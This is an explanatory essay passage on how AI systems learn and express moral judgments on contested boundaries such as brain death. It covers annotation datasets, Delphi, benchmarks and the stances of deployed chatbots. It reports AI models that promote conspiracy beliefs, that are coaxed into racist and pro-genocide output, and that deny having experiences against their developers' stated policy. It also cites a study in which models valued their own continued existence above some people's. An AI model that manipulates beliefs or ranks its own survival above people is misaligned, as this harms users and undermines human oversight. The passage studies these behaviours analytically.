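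Other experiments help explain why open argument works. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people, including professional canvassers and champion debaters, in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, mainly because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Tailoring may matter less, since Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that personalized or interactive messages persuaded much better than one generic message. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI could lower people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but did not raise it. A yes-or-no label would not record this drop in confidence unless the person also switched sides.

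Even a modest number of these conversations could affect a dataset. Suppose a fifth of annotators have had a conversation that raises their chance of answering "dead" by 21 percentage points. The overall share of "dead" answers would rise by about four points, far more than the standard error, which is at most half a point in a sample of 10,000 labels. If a developer then trained the next chatbot on those labels, it might argue for the same answer, which would now appear to have more public support. Asking annotators whether they had discussed the subject with a chatbot would at least reveal this source of drift.

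### Corrected or merely moved

A judgment is corrected when it changes because someone has learned a relevant fact, understood the question or noticed a mistake in their reasoning. If it changes for another reason, such as how many blue dots the person saw earlier, it has only been moved. The two kinds of change look the same in a table of labels.

An experiment can distinguish informing people from misleading them when the truth is known. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory. Participants also trusted AI more, and found it more informative, after it had argued for the conspiracy, so their sense of having learned something was unreliable. Later corrections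 reversed the false beliefs, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote them.

The same approach works for the factual parts of a judgment about death. If a woman calls a brain-dead patient alive because she thinks he can hear, and changes her answer after learning that he can't, she has corrected a mistake. The time phrases in the study by Gomes and colleagues corrected a misunderstanding of the question. Changing the order or mix of cases gives people no new information about a particular patient, so a resulting change in judgment isn't a correction if the standard is supposed to stay fixed.

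It is not always obvious whether the standard should stay fixed. Levari and colleagues suggest that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but that a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. They also say their own questions about dots, faces and proposals had no objectively correct answers. Their data show that judgments shifted and what caused the shift, but their view that the ethics judgments should have stayed the same depends on what they think an ethics board is for.

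True information can raise the same difficulty. Suppose a man calls a brain-dead patient dead, then changes his answer to "alive" after learning that T.K.'s body grew and healed for nearly two decades without a working brain. An experiment could confirm that he understood the facts, that they caused the change, and that he still answered "alive" a month later. People who accept all these results could still disagree about whether he had corrected a mistake. Someone who thinks death is the end of the organism could say he had, while someone who thinks it is the end of consciousness would say that a vivid but irrelevant fact had swayed him.

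## Models trained on human moral judgments

Developers who train models on human moral judgments have to decide what to do with the cases on which people disagreed. The first large projects, in 2020 and 2021, mostly dropped those cases or settled them by majority vote, so that a model would learn one verdict per case. Later projects have tried to keep every annotator's answer.

### ETHICS and the cases it left out

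Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) to test whether a language model can predict moral judgments that most people share. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model reads a first-person account of something the narrator did and predicts whether people would call it clearly wrong.

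Paid online crowdworkers wrote the brief scenarios. Five others labeled each one, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least four agreed. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and these required 95 percent agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues also avoided subjects they considered divisive, such as mercy killing.

The forum's own verdicts are less reliable than that threshold. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* that readers post comments with one of five tags, and other readers vote those comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot gives the post the tag of the top-scoring comment. The official verdict is therefore the view in one popular comment, not a count of everyone's opinions.

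Leaving out disputed cases makes sense if the aim is to catch a model that classifies cruelty as acceptable, but it is a poor way to teach a boundary. In the Ohio survey, the share of respondents who called the patient dead was 86.2 percent for the brain-dead patient, 57.2 percent for the comatose patient, and 34.1 percent for the vegetative patient. Suppose a developer asks five random respondents about each patient and applies the four-out-of-five rule. If p is the share who answer "dead", the chance that at least four of the five give that answer is p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p). Swapping p and 1 − p gives the chance that at least four answer "alive".

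| Patient | Kept as "dead" | Kept as "alive" | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain death | 86% | Under 1% | 14% |
| Coma | 29% | 11% | 60% |
| Vegetative state | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The developer would most often discard the comatose patient, about whom people disagree most. If that patient stayed in the dataset, a near-even split would appear as a clear case, usually with a label that contradicts the law. A larger panel would prevent that mistake but exclude more borderline cases. With a hundred voters and a 95 percent threshold, all three patients would almost always drop out, leaving only patients whom nearly everyone would readily call dead or alive.

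A well-designed model might at least be less confident about kinds of cases that were missing from its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 cases on which people had split, and found that their models were poor at distinguishing these from the clear ones. The training explains this result, because a model trained with log loss on only near-unanimous cases does best by being confident about all of them.

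The models of 2020 had mixed success on the clear cases. The best model on the commonsense part got about 90 percent of the ordinary test items right, but only about 63 percent of a harder set, where guessing would get 50 percent.

*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset modeled on ETHICS, also excludes examples with split evaluations. Using such datasets to compare two countries' values is risky because each country's most disputed cases are missing. In the survey of critical-care staff described earlier, 94.7 percent in Norway and 36.4 percent in Japan accepted brain death as a valid determination of death. At those rates, a panel of five would keep the case 97 percent of the time in Norway but only 46 percent of the time in Japan.

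### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, gave a moral verdict on almost anything a visitor typed. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank, and described the model in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Their journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), adds newer comparisons.

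The judgments came from four existing datasets, including ETHICS, and mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Software then generated more items from them. For example, it changed "kind" to "rude" in the statement that protecting others' feelings is kind, and labeled the result false. It also combined short descriptions of actions with different backgrounds and intentions. The 1.7 million items therefore come from far fewer separate human judgments.

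Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from T5, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters. They started with a version already trained on questions about everyday physical and social facts, then trained it further on the Norm Bank. For each situation, Delphi outputs a class (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short comment, such as "it's rude".

Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8 percent of the Norm Bank examples it had not seen, but the scoring was fairly lenient. The researchers merged "good" with "up to the individual" when they calculated two-way accuracy, so a model was not penalized for calling an act good when people merely tolerate it. For the written comments, three raters decided by majority whether an answer was plausible, which is a lower standard than whether they would have given that answer themselves.

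Delphi could adjust its judgments to the details of a situation. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple actions. The added context always moved Delphi's judgment in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched 74.5 percent of the time.

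The public sent Delphi more than four million queries and found stranger answers. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements. The site added a disclaimer within days and later required visitors to accept terms before asking anything.

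Some queries concerned technologies that hardly anyone has had to judge. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". A person could defend both answers by arguing that a cyborg keeps part of a human body. But Delphi gave no reasons, and without human judgments to compare with its answers, nobody can tell whether it applied a concept sensibly to a new case or reacted to how people use the two words.

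Newer general-purpose models do much better on tests like these. In the journal version's comparison, GPT-3, from 2020, matched the Norm Bank's labels 60.2 percent of the time, and GPT-4, from 2023, matched them 79.5 percent of the time, roughly halving the error. When Jiang and colleagues first showed GPT-3 some labeled examples, its score rose to 82.8 percent, higher than GPT-4's score without examples. Many of GPT-4's remaining errors may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with the Norm Bank's way of labeling rather than with morality. This weakens the researchers' conclusion, which they based on those errors, that general training does not fully teach a model to predict moral judgments.

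Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) found that GPT-4 did far better on ETHICS than earlier models, and they concluded that learning common human values is not the hard problem for AI ethics. Today's models are several generations more advanced and no longer have serious difficulty with clear everyday cases. This supports Barnett's view that language models have largely learned the ordinary use of moral concepts, but it doesn't show how they would handle the cases the datasets left out.

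### Description or verdict

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that people should consider a system like Delphi unsafe, however accurate it becomes. Jiang and colleagues had described Delphi as a model of what people judge to be right, not of what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a system gives a moral verdict when it outputs "it's wrong", whatever its builders intended.

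They also point out that the Norm Bank mixes different kinds of "should". Delphi advised against coffee for Mormons because of a religious rule and for pregnant women because of health. It labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", although doing so is unwise rather than immoral. Survey answers about whether a patient is dead mix different questions in the same way.

Their deeper objection is that such a model can at best reproduce the average answer of the people who supplied its data, as of the time they supplied it. They argue that moral views develop because people challenge the accepted answer and sometimes overturn it, and a machine that repeats the average can't take part in that process. It may even discourage the process, since nobody can hold the machine responsible or make it defend its position.

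In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues reply that they released the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, without endorsing them, and that Delphi is not ready to guide decisions. They cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people agree on many moral questions. They concede that a model trained on crowdworkers' answers will learn the crowd's prejudices. To correct for this, they draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgments, and later added that principles of justice may overrule widely held beliefs.

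The first objection applies more to how Delphi words its answers than to its training. Delphi could make clear whose judgment it is predicting by replacing "It's wrong" with "about 80 percent of these American raters would call this wrong." The objection about averages is harder to answer, because reporting how many people agreed would not have made the labels of 1857 any less unjust to Dred Scott.

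The researchers tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 kinds of people, producing 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them, most often those about poor people and people from countries in conflict. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", it rejected only 0.2 percent. Delphi had apparently learned, to some extent, to distinguish the rights people have in practice from those they should have.

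The test works because the researchers treated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as correct, whatever the crowdworkers thought. They then collected new judgments on 78,131 queries from the public site and retrained the model, which cut the two error rates to 0.7 and 0.1 percent. For brain death, they would have no comparable declaration for deciding which answers to count as errors.

### One output for each annotator

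Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran (2022) trained models to predict each annotator's label separately. Their main design uses one language model with a separate output, called a head, for each annotator. Across seven yes-or-no tasks about hate speech and emotions, this did at least as well as training on majority labels, even when the goal was to predict the majority. Differences among the heads also matched disagreement among the annotators better than traditional measures of a model's uncertainty did.

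Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tested a similar design on the values behind political and social arguments. One argument favored a multi-party system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator might connect this with equal opportunity for everyone, while another might connect it with achievement and personal security. The dataset contains 9,324 arguments, and the researchers used the labels of the four annotators, out of 39, who had labeled the most arguments in common. They restricted the test to eight frequently chosen values. The version with shared heads works as follows:

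1. A language model called BERT turns the argument into a list of numbers that summarizes its content.
2. Four heads, one for each annotator, read the same summary. For each of the eight values, every head predicts whether its annotator would say that the argument expresses that value.
3. During training, the program compares each head with its own annotator's labels. It adjusts both that head and the shared language model to reduce the errors.
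4. For a new argument, the program compares the four predictions for each value. If they differ, it flags the argument as one on which people will disagree about that value.

The researchers compared this with a separate model for each annotator, and with a single model that receives the annotator's number along with the text. They also tried a direct method that ignores individual annotators and learns from past arguments to predict whether the four will agree. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that people disputed, recall is the share of disputed cases that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two into one score from 0 to 1.

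| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each annotator | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| A shared model with one head per annotator | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| One model given the annotator's number | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Direct prediction, BERT | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Direct prediction, Llama 3.1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The methods that imitated individual people did worse than random guessing. One likely reason is that many values are absent from most arguments, so each head can make few errors by usually predicting "no". The heads then give the same answer even where the people disagreed. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers balanced the data for the direct method by adding paraphrases of the rarer cases, which they couldn't do for the other methods.

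Predicting a person's usual answers is therefore different from predicting where people will disagree. Predicting disagreement directly would help a developer identify which patient descriptions need more than a handful of raters, and Homayounirad and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to collect more labels. But it treats a 3–1 split and a 2–2 split the same, and it doesn't identify who disagrees or why. The Llama version also did worse on the values that people disputed more often.

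### Choosing a jury and counting enough people

Once a model can predict how individual annotators would label something, someone has to choose whose judgments count. Jury learning, a method from Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022), lets the developer make that choice explicitly. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men with certain backgrounds. The model picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label a comment, and combines the predicted labels. When content moderators chose their own juries for detecting abusive comments, their choices changed 14 percent of the classifications.

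With jury learning, a hospital could see how the verdict on brain death changes when half the jurors belong to a community that rejects the brain standard. The hospital would still have to decide how many seats that community should have. In an ordinary dataset, each community's share depends on who happened to sign up for the work, so jury learning at least makes the choice explicit.

Predicting a group's answers requires data from enough of its members. Lora Aroyo and colleagues (2023) created DICES, a dataset of conversations between people and a chatbot, to show how judgments of safety vary. In one part, 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds each rated all 350 conversations. In the other, about 60 to 70 people from the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations.

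The number of raters strongly affects how precisely a dataset measures disagreement. If 81 percent of a population would call a reply unsafe, a panel of five gives an estimate with a standard error of about 18 percentage points, while a panel of 123 reduces it to about 3.5. But 123 ratings on each of 350 conversations add up to 43,050, enough for five people to rate each of 8,610 conversations. A developer on a fixed budget therefore has to choose between measuring disagreement well on a few cases and measuring it poorly on many. When a boundary has only a few difficult combinations of features, it is better to spend the budget on measuring those well.

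The Learning with Disagreements competitions, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, compared methods for this kind of data. One dataset from 2023 contained tweets about Brexit that six people had labeled for hate speech. Three of the six were Muslim immigrants in Britain, so a majority vote could hide a difference in judgment between people whom such tweets often target and the other three.

The 2025 competition had two tasks, predicting the split of labels and predicting individual annotators' answers. Its datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi won both tasks with a language model that was given examples of an annotator's earlier labels before predicting new ones. Performance fell sharply without those examples, so general knowledge of language wasn't enough to predict how a particular person would answer.

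Another team had models generate several answers and pick the one that scored best, a technique that helps with mathematics. This did not reliably help, but averaging several answers did. One solution to a mathematical problem can be better than the others, but when the target is a 60–40 split in judgments, choosing one answer can discard the information the model is supposed to predict.

One of the 2025 datasets, VariErr, also offers a way to separate mistakes from sincere disagreement. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and gave a reason for each label. Later they judged whether the reasons, including their own, were valid. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotator rejected their own reason for it, and kept it as a legitimate alternative if they stood by that reason. The same procedure could distinguish a person who called a brain-dead patient alive because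 they misread the description from one who believes that a beating heart means life. It would miss the errors of people who stand by a factually false reason, such as the belief that the patient can hear.

### What "better than humans" can mean

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compares how three language models and nearly 700 human annotators judged whether a text expresses a concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The annotators had labeled more than 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. They often disagreed with one another, so the researchers needed a way to decide which labels were right.

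They used a statistical model that estimates the correct label and each annotator's reliability together. For a text with labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability that the true answer is k is

Pr(true answer = k) ∝ π_k × θ₁(y₁ | k) × θ₂(y₂ | k) × …

Here π_k is how common answer k is overall, and θ_j(y | k) is the chance that annotator j gives label y when the truth is k. The model estimates these chances from the labels across all the texts, starting from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong.

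An invented example shows how the result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose half of all texts express care. One annotator flags care in 90 percent of the texts that express it and 10 percent of those that don't. Two others flag it in 50 percent and 10 percent, respectively. If only the first annotator flags a text, the weight for "present" is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 and the weight for "absent" is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The probability that care is present is 0.225/(0.225 + 0.081), or about 74 percent, even though two of the three annotators did not flag it.

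By this standard, the language models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average they missed 19.4 percent of the moral content, compared with 52.7 percent for people, but wrongly flagged 16.1 percent of the texts without any, compared with 10.1 percent for people. Some rankings rest on very few annotators. Only six people labeled the Reddit comments, and on fairness two of the three models ranked slightly below the middle.

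How well language models perform also depends on how researchers define the right answer, because the same answers to the same texts can look worse under one definition than under another. Skorski and Landowska cite an earlier comparison that used strict majority votes and also favored the language models, but they object that this rule excluded subtler moral content. In their other work, they had counted a value as present if any annotator saw it, and under that rule the language models missed more than expected.

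Estimating a true label is reasonable when annotators overlook something in a text. In a follow-up, an independent expert reviewed posts in which the AI had labeled much more content as moral than people had, and agreed with the AI's labels on most of them. This supports the claim that people miss moral content, though there was only one expert, who reviewed only these posts.

The method would give misleading results on judgments about death. Suppose 70 percent of annotators accept the brain standard and 30 percent believe that life lasts as long as the heartbeat. The statistical model would most likely label brain-dead patients as dead and rate the 30 percent as unreliable at recognizing death. It cannot represent an annotator who sees the patient accurately but applies a different standard.

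A model can even agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without understanding anything. If 81 percent of a population calls a patient dead, two people chosen at random will agree about that patient 69 percent of the time. A program that always prints "dead" will agree with a randomly chosen person 81 percent of the time, a higher rate only because the program never gives the minority answer.

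When there is no agreed answer, "better than humans" has to mean something narrower. A model could predict the split of opinion more accurately than a person can, identify relevant facts that people overlook, or give the same answer every time. Researchers can measure all of these. But they would have to decide which standard of death is right before they could say that a model is better at determining whether a brain-dead patient is dead.

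### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a way to score a model's answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. Scoring requires correct answers, and they think researchers who build such tests assume, usually without noticing, that objective moral facts exist and that the test's labels record them.

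LaCroix and Luccioni especially criticize the use of moral dilemmas as test questions. In one well-known pair, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by diverting it toward one person and in the other by pushing one person off a footbridge into its path. Under a theory that counts only consequences, the bystander should act in both cases. A Kantian would at least refuse to push the person, because that uses a human being merely as a means. Philosophers invented the pair to expose this conflict between theories and between people's intuitions, so treating one answer as correct defeats its purpose. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if they are wrong about the nature of morality, a benchmark for ethics would fail because real-world situations are so varied. They recommend talking about values rather than ethics, because the word "values" raises the question of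 whose values a system has.

One reply is that predicting judgments is a well-defined task. The question "What share of Ohio adults in 2004 would call this patient dead?" has a correct answer whether or not there are moral facts (86.2 percent, give or take sampling error). Jiang and colleagues rely on this idea when they describe Delphi as a predictor of American participants' judgments. The reply defends the task successfully, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim under attack, that a high score makes a model ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept the reply, since it specifies whose judgments the test is about.

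Researchers have often blurred the two claims. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define the moral terms they used. The review lists ETHICS and Delphi among the projects whose models make moral judgments from data about what people think. In a later survey of 69 papers, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that tests of language models' ethical competence mainly check whether the models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

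The argument for impossibility is too strong in one respect. LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that different moral theories often recommend the same action. A test made of such cases can't certify that a model is ethical, but it can detect faults that are wrong on almost any theory, such as approving of gratuitous torture. ETHICS can serve this limited purpose. Boundary concepts can't be tested this way, because the theories differ on the patients for whom a hospital would need such a concept.

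### A new technology that splits an old category

None of these studies tests what happens when a new technology splits an old category, as ventilators did with "dead" in the 1950s. The researchers usually test models on randomly held-out cases, which come from the same period and the same kinds of annotators as the training cases. The example of hospital records from before ventilators showed that a model can score perfectly on such a test whichever rule it has learned.

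Some studies do test generalization, but to unfamiliar kinds of text and other theories of morality. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 16 datasets, including tweets, news, survey questions and descriptions of other cultures, and found that asking about all the moral categories at once works better than asking about them one at a time. On Reddit comments, this raised the F1 score for recognizing concerns about authority from 0.21 to 0.43. The results are useful evidence that a model can generalize in these ways, but people had already decided how the categories apply to the situations the texts describe.

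Delphi's 259 new situations come somewhat closer, because they combine familiar features in ways its training data lacked. They involve things like ignoring a friend's phone call or mowing the lawn late at night. Most people can judge these immediately by weighing considerations they already have, whereas the doctors who first saw a warm body without a working brain had no settled answer to apply.

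The historical test would be difficult to run properly. A researcher could remove every judgment about ventilated patients from the moral training data, but the underlying language model would already have been trained on decades of argument about brain death. The test would need a model trained only on text written before ventilators existed. The researcher could then ask it about ventilated patients and compare its answers with those of the first doctors to treat them and with the laws that followed.

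A test on a future case would avoid this problem. Researchers could store a model's predictions about a technology that few people have yet considered, including how opinion will divide and which features people will say matter. They could then survey the same population every few years. The scoring would have to allow for people with no opinion, since there might be many at first. In 1954, when Schwab's patient was on a ventilator in Boston, an accurate prediction would have been that most people had not yet formed a view, which a dataset that accepts only "dead" or "alive" could not record.

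## How deployed language models handle contested boundaries

A family wondering whether a relative on a ventilator is dead is more likely to ask a general-purpose chatbot than a research system like Delphi. A useful answer might report the local law, or explain who disagrees with it and why. If hospital software runs on the same model, the model may also have to treat the patient as dead or alive, for example when it drafts a record or books an operating room. A model could do one of these tasks well and another badly.

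No study appears to have tested how released models answer questions about brain death. The closest, *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions About Prolonged Disorders* (Bagnato, Boccagni and Bonavita, 2025), tested two ChatGPT models on 57 questions that a relative might ask about the vegetative state and similar conditions, in English and Italian. Two reviewers evaluated the answers, and the researchers also checked whether the tone was empathetic. Patients in these conditions are legally alive, so the questions could not show how a model responds when the law counts a patient as dead but the family does not.

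### Neutral answers, verdicts and denials

On abortion, models often avoid a verdict. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) took opinions from tweets, attributed them to a friend of the user, and asked models in English and five other languages whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral. Asked about abortion, Anthropic's Claude answered that reasonable people disagree, mentioned bodily autonomy and religious belief among the issues, and offered facts instead of a position. The researchers labeled this answer "Neutral". It is closer to declining than to describing the dispute, because it doesn't explain who holds which view or why.

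Anthropic tested fuller answers in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as one essay for a policy and one against it. By the company's measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides alike in 94 percent of pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, so its own score calls for some caution.

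Neutrality is hard to measure. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort the chatbot Grok's claims about abortion into "for", "against" and "neutral". One of the 15 examples given to GPT-5.4 reports a medical review that found a fetus is unlikely to feel pain until after the sixth month. That sentence contains no opinion on abortion, but it helps one side. Whoever labels it has to decide whether neutrality depends on what a sentence states or on its likely effect on a reader.

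Models give verdicts more freely about animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested whether 17 models recognized statements that discriminate against animals because of their species and, in a separate task, whether they judged the discrimination wrong. They recognized it 86 percent of the time on average, but the most critical model called it wrong in only 53.1 percent of cases. Across all the models, the rate of calling it wrong was lowest for using animals as meat (28 percent) and highest for fur (49 percent). Models that had learned common attitudes from text would probably show this order, since most people eat meat and far fewer wear fur.

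Reasoning models did not consistently show more moral concern for animals either. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before it answers, showed 8 percent more than the same company's ordinary chat model, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was near the bottom, at 22.8 percent. A developer who hoped that reasoning would lead a model to the right boundary would have to explain this difference.

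Models' statements about their own moral status are the least informative. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, argues that developers train models to deny having experiences and that the models would give this denial whether or not it was true. If so, the denial is not evidence about whether a model is conscious, because by Bayes' theorem an answer changes the odds only if conscious and non-conscious models differ in how likely they are to give it. The same applies to a trained "I'm not sure."

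Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behavior, wrote in June 2025 that the company's models should explain that consciousness has no agreed definition or test. She acknowledged that they often just answered "no" when asked whether they were conscious. That denial, the models' most common answer, was inconsistent with both the evidence and OpenAI's written policy.

### Answers that depend on wording and language

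*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that models' stated positions on moral dilemmas tended to depend on whether a sentence was phrased positively or negatively, rather than on the situation it described. A model with this fault might agree that a hospital should keep a brain-dead woman on a ventilator, and then agree that it should not. The study also criticizes the usual ways of testing models, because questions that permit only "yes" or "no" lead models to endorse positions they otherwise would not, and AI graders tend to miss the difference between abstaining and taking a side.

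Some apparent wording effects are only noise. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sent identical prompts to three models days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8 percent, and GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, 85.6 percent. If a researcher asked GPT-5.6-Luna two versions of each question, once each, and 14 percent of its answers differed, that would be no more than the model's ordinary inconsistency. The same result from either Claude model would be strong evidence that wording matters.

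The language of the prompt affects a model's moral judgments most when a case leaves its legal or institutional setting unclear. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested a model in nine languages, comparing its average ratings of how acceptable various acts were. The averages varied more between languages when a case only hinted at its institutional background. When the case stated that background outright, they varied about as much as in cases with no institutional content. Ratings in Thai changed the most, from fairly permissive for the ambiguous version to much stricter for the explicit one.

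That suggests naming the patient's jurisdiction in the question, as in "Does Florida law count her as dead?", a simple precaution that nobody seems to have tried on questions about death. A model asked only "Is she dead?" has to assume a legal system, and it may assume one associated with the language of the question. With the jurisdiction named, a Japanese speaker in Miami and an English speaker in Osaka should get answers that depend on where the patient is.

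The language of a prompt can change which considerations a model raises. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave Anthropic's models a simulated decision about whether to launch a nuclear strike. The prompt didn't mention civilians, ethics or suffering, but in the scenario where a launch was least justified, Claude Sonnet still used moral language in 80 percent of the Japanese runs and 93 percent of the French ones. The researchers chose their list of moral words after reading the models' reasoning, so the exact figures are exploratory. A nuclear strike isn't a boundary question, but the answer a family gets about a ventilator could likewise depend on whether the model mentions the patient's dignity.

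### Reporting the law of a place

Questions about what the law says in a given place usually have correct answers, so knowledge of the law should be the easiest of the three abilities to test. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, on Chinese reproductive regulations, which govern what clinics may do with embryos. They turned 168 articles of the regulations into 986 questions, of which 80 were objective and 906 called for a judgment. Some answers contradicted themselves and others violated basic moral intuitions. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models were too unreliable to counsel patients on their own.

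Today's models are several generations newer, and many can look up a regulation before they answer. That should prevent many of the errors that came from not knowing the rule, but it helps less when it is hard to tell which rule applies. For example, whether a frozen embryo is a child in Alabama depends on whether the user is asking about a lawsuit or a criminal charge, and an accurate quotation from the wrong statute would mislead them.

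The patient's beliefs can also be part of the law, as in New Jersey's religious exemption from the brain-death standard. If a chatbot has a memory from an earlier conversation that the user's father is an Orthodox Jew, that fact is relevant to the father's legal status. But the chatbot should not tell the user that brain death is a fiction just because the user would probably prefer that answer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI now draws nearly the same distinction, asking its models to use memories and context to understand what a person intends, but not to take a side merely because the person would probably like to hear it.

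### Acting on a boundary

When a task requires a model to draw a line, it can't just list perspectives. Some evidence suggests that models then depart from their stated views, though none of it concerns death. Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra (2025) asked language models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or rejected those values, across the cultures of 12 countries and 11 social topics. Stated values and chosen actions often did not match, and the size of the gap depended on the model and the situation. The models were only choosing between written descriptions of actions, so the gap in a working system could be larger or smaller.

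*Speciesism in AI* found that language models' questionnaire answers were a poor guide to their behavior in tasks closer to ordinary use. On questionnaires, the models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did. But when choosing whom to save, they picked one human over several animals more often than people did. They also frequently wrote text that excused harm to farmed animals but refused to do the same for other species.

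Forced choices can mislead in the opposite direction. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to fit a utility to each outcome. For some models, the utility of their own continued existence was higher than that of some people's, which seems inconsistent with their routine denials that they matter morally. The result may show a hidden priority, but it may also be partly an artifact of the format, which gives models no way to abstain. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* finds the same fault in yes-or-no tests.

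Writing tasks show little about a model's own position, because users can ask it to write for either side. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), Claude wrote headlines for and against abortion rights in several South Asian languages, including one about protesters who call abortion murder in the womb. Claude was following instructions, so the headlines are not evidence of what it believes about fetuses.

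The most useful experiment for a hospital would have a model complete a record, update a donor list and answer a family's questions, all about the same patient, and check whether the three outputs agree. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* leaves open whether models whose stated positions shift with wording also fail to follow operational instructions. Until someone tests this, a hospital has no good reason to assume that a model that explains brain death well to a family can also be trusted with the donor list.

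### What developers write down

Developers supplement what a model learns from raters with written guidance on how it should behave. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model asked a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal should present the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". For questions about fundamental human rights violations, such as whether slavery should be legal, it should plainly state that the violations are wrong. The document also says that a model shouldn't refuse a topic merely because it is controversial, on the ground that silence favors the status quo.

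OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that part of the motive is to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company can't avoid this entirely, because somebody there had to decide that euthanasia is an open question and slavery a closed one. Nearly everyone today would agree with both decisions. In 1857, though, slavery was the most contested question in American politics, and a company that sorted questions by how much people disagreed would have told its model to present both sides. The rule gives the right answer about slavery because the people who wrote it already had a moral view, and it includes no method for identifying the next question that should be closed.

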